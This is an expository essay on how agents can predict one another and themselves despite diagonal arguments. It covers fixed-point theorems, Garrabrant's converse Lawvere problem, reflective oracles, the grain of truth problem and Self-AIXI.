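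The first version of *Diagonalization* claimed that two agents cannot predict each other, because this would start an infinite regress. Nesov replied in a comment that this follows only if one of them acts contrary to the other's prediction. Otherwise, agents can reason about each other without any regress, much as a Python program can print a Java program that prints the original Python program, without either program having to be larger than the other.

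habryka accepted the correction and rewrote the argument around rock-paper-scissors. If A predicts rock and plays paper, then B, who predicts paper, plays scissors, so A's prediction was wrong. Both players cannot predict perfectly and also play the winning reply. The trouble comes from their conflicting aims, since two friends who want to meet at the same café can both predict correctly where the other will go.

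Nesov also objected to habryka's use of "diagonalize". He uses it to mean that an agent prevents a predictor from making its prediction, not that an agent predicts a weaker opponent in order to exploit it. The more powerful agent also doesn't always gain by being unpredictable. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will leave behind a second box containing $1,000. If the predictor is weak, a powerful agent could simulate it and take both boxes, but a predictor that expects this will leave the closed box empty. Nesov argues that the agent should keep its reasoning simple enough for the predictor to follow.

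### Approximate models

Real agents seldom need exact predictions. A reader of *Strange Loops*, a forum essay on self-reference, objected that the difficulty of self-modelling seems to come from demanding perfect accuracy. Real agents have to find imperfect but useful abstractions for everything they predict, and the reader saw no reason why predicting themselves should be different.

Demski and Garrabrant answer complaints of this sort with a story in which a programmer objects that a theorist's model is intractable. The theorist replies that the model is meant to help people understand something that will also matter for programs they do want to run, and was never meant to be run itself. Demski and Garrabrant add that what makes a model intractable can also make it too unlike the thing it is supposed to explain. They think this is true of AIXI, because embedded agents have to solve problems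 that are "different in kind" from approximating an ideal Bayesian.

The story is a good defence of studying idealized agents, but it does not show that the diagonal argument still applies to approximate models. Whether it applies to the road map depends on how far the team can move the road. Suppose the map only has to be accurate to within 100 metres. If the team can build at most 50 metres to either side of the planned route, a map of that route will be accurate enough whatever the team does. If the team can build up to 300 metres to either side, it can always build more than 100 metres from the route on the map. So the reader's objection succeeds when the world's reaction to a prediction is small compared with the error the agent can tolerate. An opponent will look for a larger reaction. A choice between two bills leaves no margin for error, since a definite prediction is either right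 or wrong, and the only way to hedge is to give a probability.

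## Probabilistic answers and reflective oracles

Swapping yes and no changes every possible answer, as the diagonal argument requires. Suppose instead that an agent predicts it will raise its hand with probability p, and then raises it with probability 1 − p. A prediction of 0.9 leads to a probability of 0.1, but a prediction of 1/2 leads to a probability of 1/2. An agent that predicts 1/2 is therefore right about itself, although that prediction is as uninformative as possible.

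This is a case of Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which implies that every continuous function f from [0,1] to itself has a fixed point. This holds because the difference f(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1, and since it changes continuously, it must equal 0 for some p in [0,1].

The theorem also holds in higher dimensions, which matters for games with more than two moves. Two players of rock-paper-scissors cannot both correctly predict a definite move and play the winning reply. But each could instead predict the probabilities of the other's moves, and play paper as often as it expects rock, scissors as often as it expects paper, and rock as often as it expects scissors. If B plays rock with probability r and both predict correctly, then A plays paper with probability r, so B plays scissors with probability r, so A plays rock with probability r. Continuing this way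 shows that both players play every move with the same probability, 1/3. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing, because every reply does equally well against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often.

Probabilities don't help if the response to them changes abruptly. Suppose a road crew builds to the south whenever the map gives "north" a probability above 1/2, and otherwise builds to the north. No probability is correct, since the road is certain to be in the south if the map gives 0.51 and certain to be in the north if it gives 0.5. Brouwer's theorem does not apply because the response is not continuous.

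### Garrabrant's open problem

In *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017, reissued 2018) asked whether there is a space X with a continuous map from X onto the set of all continuous functions from X to [0,1]. Here X is the space of all agents, with some notion of which agents are close together. Each agent observes one other agent and then takes one of two actions, possibly at random. Its policy gives the probability of the first action for every agent it might observe. The map takes each agent to its policy, so a small change in an agent must make only a small change in its policy, and every continuous policy must belong to some agent.

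Neither diagonalization nor counting rules out such an X, though Garrabrant says people often guess at first that one of them does. If X existed, Lawvere's theorem would imply only that every continuous function from [0,1] to itself has a fixed point, which is true. The counting argument fails because there can be relatively few continuous functions. For example, a continuous function on the real line is determined by its values at the rational numbers, so there are no more of these functions than there are real numbers.

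A positive answer would also have connected Lawvere's theorem with Brouwer's theorem and related fixed-point theorems, which are used to prove that Nash equilibria and logical inductors exist. With a suitable X, Brouwer's theorem for the interval would follow directly from Lawvere's.

One of the two variants Garrabrant ruled out replaces the interval with a circle. Rotating a circle by half a turn is continuous and moves every point, so the usual diagonal argument shows that no such X exists. Any proposed construction of X for the interval that would also work for a circle must therefore contain a mistake.

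The other variant asks for a homeomorphism, a continuous one-to-one correspondence whose inverse is also continuous. Sam Eisenstat proved that this is impossible, because a homeomorphism would provide a continuous way of choosing a fixed point for every continuous function from [0,1] to itself, and no such way exists. For example, the function that adds 0.01 to every number but never goes above 1 has only the fixed point 1. The function that subtracts 0.01 but never goes below 0 has only the fixed point 0. The two functions are never more than 0.02 apart, yet their fixed points are at opposite ends of the interval.

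A commenter questioned whether agents should be continuous. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. The best reply switches abruptly between heads and tails when the opponent's probability of heads crosses 1/2, so a continuous agent cannot always play the best reply.

*Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere* (McCallum, 2020) gave a negative answer for ordinary topological spaces, wherever the functions from X to [0,1] themselves form a space in the standard sense. McCallum argues that Lawvere's proof constructs its fixed point explicitly, whereas Brouwer's theorem has no constructive proof. This contrast holds for a square, since some computable continuous maps from the square to itself have no computable fixed point. It is doubtful for the interval, where every computable continuous map from the interval to itself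 has a computable fixed point. Repeatedly halving the interval either reaches a midpoint that is a fixed point or closes in on one. McCallum's proof relies on a map of the interval with no computable fixed point, so the negative answer seems to need a further argument.

McCallum also found a positive answer to a looser question, in which X has one notion of closeness when its members act and a coarser one when others observe them. The members of this space are strings of 0s and 1s of uncountable length, and McCallum concedes that it may be too big for practical use. Higuchi notes that the looser version also requires the function built in the diagonal argument to remain continuous under the coarser notion. Higuchi's survey describes the scope of McCallum's "proposed connection" between the two theorems but does not reproduce the topological proofs.

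### An oracle that can answer at random

Eisenstat took another route and replaced continuity with computability. His agents are programs that can flip coins and consult a reflective oracle. The oracle takes questions of the form "Does machine M output 1 on input x with probability greater than p?", where M may consult the same oracle. If M always outputs 0 or 1, the rules are simple:

- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
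- If the probability is less than p, the oracle answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any chance of yes.

If M sometimes runs forever on an input, the oracle treats those runs as though they had halted and divides their probability between the outputs 0 and 1 in some way. It must use the same split for every query about M on that input.

Suppose a machine queries the oracle on whether the machine itself outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let *a* be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − *a*. If *a* were less than 1/2, this probability would be above 1/2 and the oracle would always have to answer yes, so *a* would be 1, a contradiction. If *a* were more than 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer no, so *a* would be 0, again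 a contradiction. So *a* must be 1/2. The machine then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the rules allow the oracle to answer randomly.

This machine responds as abruptly as the road crew, but it can never determine its exact probability. It can narrow the range arbitrarily far by asking the oracle about 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten questions locate the probability to within about a thousandth. However, the machine cannot distinguish a probability of exactly 1/2 from one very slightly higher. The oracle's random answers provide the values between the two sides of the jump that made the crew unpredictable.

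In *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (2017), Eisenstat proved that a single machine with a reflective oracle can take the number of any policy computable with the same oracle, along with an input to that policy, and output 1 with the probability that the policy gives. Unlike an ordinary computable table, the table of these probabilities has no missing entries and still includes every [0,1]-valued function that machines with the oracle can compute.

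The main step in the proof turns machines that may run forever into machines that stop. Suppose the oracle assigns probability q to a machine outputting 1. A second machine uses the oracle to check whether q is above 1/2, then flips a fair coin. On heads, it outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. On tails, it repeats the procedure on the half of the interval [0, 1] that contains q. This machine outputs 1 with probability q, and it stops with probability 1 because each round has a 1/2 chance of ending the procedure.

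Eisenstat wrote that this answers Garrabrant's question "in spirit". Garrabrant had asked about topological spaces, and Eisenstat left that version open, but he considered computability just as satisfactory for studying agents that reason about themselves. His theorem also yields a proof of Brouwer's theorem, but he acknowledged that the proof is circular, because the proof that reflective oracles exist uses Kakutani's theorem, a generalization of Brouwer's. He agreed with a commenter that his result was what recursion theorists call the universal machine property.

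### A list of all the real numbers

*The Countable Reals* (Bauer and Hanson, 2026) answers a question like Garrabrant's by changing the logic. It constructs a topos, a mathematical universe with its own rules of reasoning, in which the natural numbers map onto the real numbers. The natural numbers also map onto the functions from the natural numbers to [0,1], so they can serve as the agents, and Brouwer's theorem does follow from Lawvere's in this universe.

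Cantor proved that every list of real numbers leaves one out by building a shrinking series of intervals, each of which avoids the next number on the list. Sometimes two intervals would both work, and the proof requires either the law of excluded middle (every statement is true or false) or an axiom of choice to choose between them. Neither excluded middle nor countable choice holds in Bauer and Hanson's universe.

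The list comes from the logician Joseph Miller. Its nth number is whatever the nth program computes from the whole list, provided that the result is in [0,1] and does not depend on how the listed numbers are written down. If each number is the probability that some agent acts, then each agent's program computes that agent's probability from the probabilities of all the agents. Cantor's procedure can be programmed, but the number it produces may depend on which approximations to the listed numbers it receives, so Miller's condition excludes it. A program that meets the condition, like a machine with a reflective oracle, cannot base its output on exact comparisons between numbers.

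### Players who are among their own hypotheses

To predict other agents, a Bayesian player needs a table of policies and beliefs about which ones the others have. It learns to predict them if those beliefs contain a grain of truth, which is the game theorists' version of realizability. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that includes the best strategy for a player who considers the whole class. Otherwise, two such players would each use a strategy the other had ruled out.

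If A's best strategy is not among B's hypotheses, B can add it, but this changes B's beliefs and may change B's best strategy, which A then has to add to its own hypotheses. The class of hypotheses has to be a fixed point of this process.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed the problem in 1993 and gave a small example. Each strategy in their example plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma by cooperating until a set time, or until somebody defects, and defecting from then on. A player who considers only strategies of this type has a best reply of the same type. Later work on richer classes of strategies produced mainly impossibility theorems.

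In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues credit a 2016 paper by Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein with the first solution to the grain of truth problem for a rich class of strategies. They say the 2016 paper concentrated on unknown games and did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they give a full proof. Their class consists of all strategies that a machine with a given reflective oracle can compute, including every ordinary computable strategy.

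The proof has to show that the best strategy stays in the class. For each player, the game and the other players form an environment that a machine with the oracle can simulate. The player can estimate the value of each action, but no finite estimate can establish that two actions are exactly equal in value. The player therefore describes to the oracle a machine that outputs 1 with probability 1/2 plus half the difference between the two values, and asks whether this probability is above 1/2. The oracle answers yes if the first action is better and no if the second is. In a tie it may answer at random, which is harmless because the actions are equally good. The class also contains a mixture of all its strategies, which a player can use to represent uncertainty about an opponent.

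One of the impossibility theorems, by John Nachbar, assumes that for every random strategy in the class there is a deterministic one that only makes moves the random strategy is reasonably likely to make. Wyeth and colleagues use a diagonal argument to show that their class breaks this assumption. They define a strategy that, at step t, queries the oracle for the t-th machine's move and then does the opposite. If the t-th machine is deterministic, its move at step t is one that this strategy would never make.

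A convergence theorem shows that in a known game that repeats forever, Bayesian players with suitable beliefs over the class eventually behave much like players in an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up choosing heads about half the time. Players need time to learn to play this way. Before then, in a game like rock-paper-scissors, a player who has often seen an opponent choose rock may sensibly choose paper.

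The second result covers any computable game, even if the players don't initially know the rules or that other players exist. These players use Thompson sampling, like the variant of AIXI that Demski and Garrabrant cite. For any margin ε, the probability that a given player's strategy is within ε of the best reply tends to 1.

### Agents that predict themselves

The same class of strategies can include an agent that predicts its own behaviour. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, chooses its next action by assuming that its later actions will follow its self-model, instead of planning its whole future. It learns this self-model from its own past choices. Catt and colleagues assumed that Self-AIXI's policy was among the policies in its self-model, but did not give a class of policies for which this was true. Wyeth and colleagues prove that a version of Self-AIXI with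 a reflective oracle satisfies the assumption.

An agent whose hypotheses include the right self-model may still make bad decisions. Catt and colleagues' proof that Self-AIXI comes to act optimally requires a further condition, which they conjectured would hold for all reasonable sets of hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* disproves this conjecture with a computable environment and a version of Solomonoff's prior for which the agent never learns to act optimally by its own beliefs, even though those beliefs contain a grain of truth. The result applies to any agent of this kind that plans a fixed number of steps ahead.

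The paper also extends the reflective oracle construction to agents with a single model of the whole world, including their own actions. Such an agent treats its choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, it can expect the copy to make the same choice it does, so it cooperates. In ordinary game theory, the rational choice is to defect, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

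A second construction in the paper, the reflective universal inductor, uses an oracle that gives agents the next prediction of a mixture over all machines that consult the oracle a limited number of times. The predictor therefore forecasts a world containing agents that use it. Machines that run forever add nothing to the forecast, whereas a reflective oracle assigns them an arbitrary output. However, all the agents must share one prior, and each can ask only a limited number of questions before it acts. They can plan only a finite number of steps ahead, though this number can grow over time.

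Agents of both kinds learn to predict accurately what they will actually see, and their behaviour approaches what the paper calls a subjective equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs. This guarantee is weak outside repeated games with known rewards. The paper proves that, for any environment and any set of deterministic policies, some beliefs make those policies a subjective equilibrium. For example, an agent that believes any departure from its policy would be catastrophic will never test that belief.

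### What the oracle costs

No computer can implement a reflective oracle, but some reflective oracles are limit-computable. This means that a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right value, though there may be no way to tell when it has settled. For example, a program can guess that some other program runs forever and change its guess if that program stops. The guess changes at most once, but until it does, there may be no way to know whether it will. An agent with a deadline would have to act on a guess that might still change, and the convergence theorems do not cover this case.

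All the agents must also consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for separate players. They think it makes sense when one agent models both itself and its environment, and speculate that it might suit members of a common culture. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes the result as "precomputed consistency", because the oracle has solved the problem of mutual prediction before the agents begin to reason.

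There is often more than one solution. If a machine asks an oracle whether the machine will output 1 with probability above 1/2, and then does what the oracle predicts, the oracle can consistently answer yes every time, no every time, or each way half the time. Similarly, two friends might each want to go to whichever of two cafés the other will choose. With one reflective oracle, both could go to the first café, and with another, both could go to the second. If each friend relied on a different oracle, they could go to different cafés.
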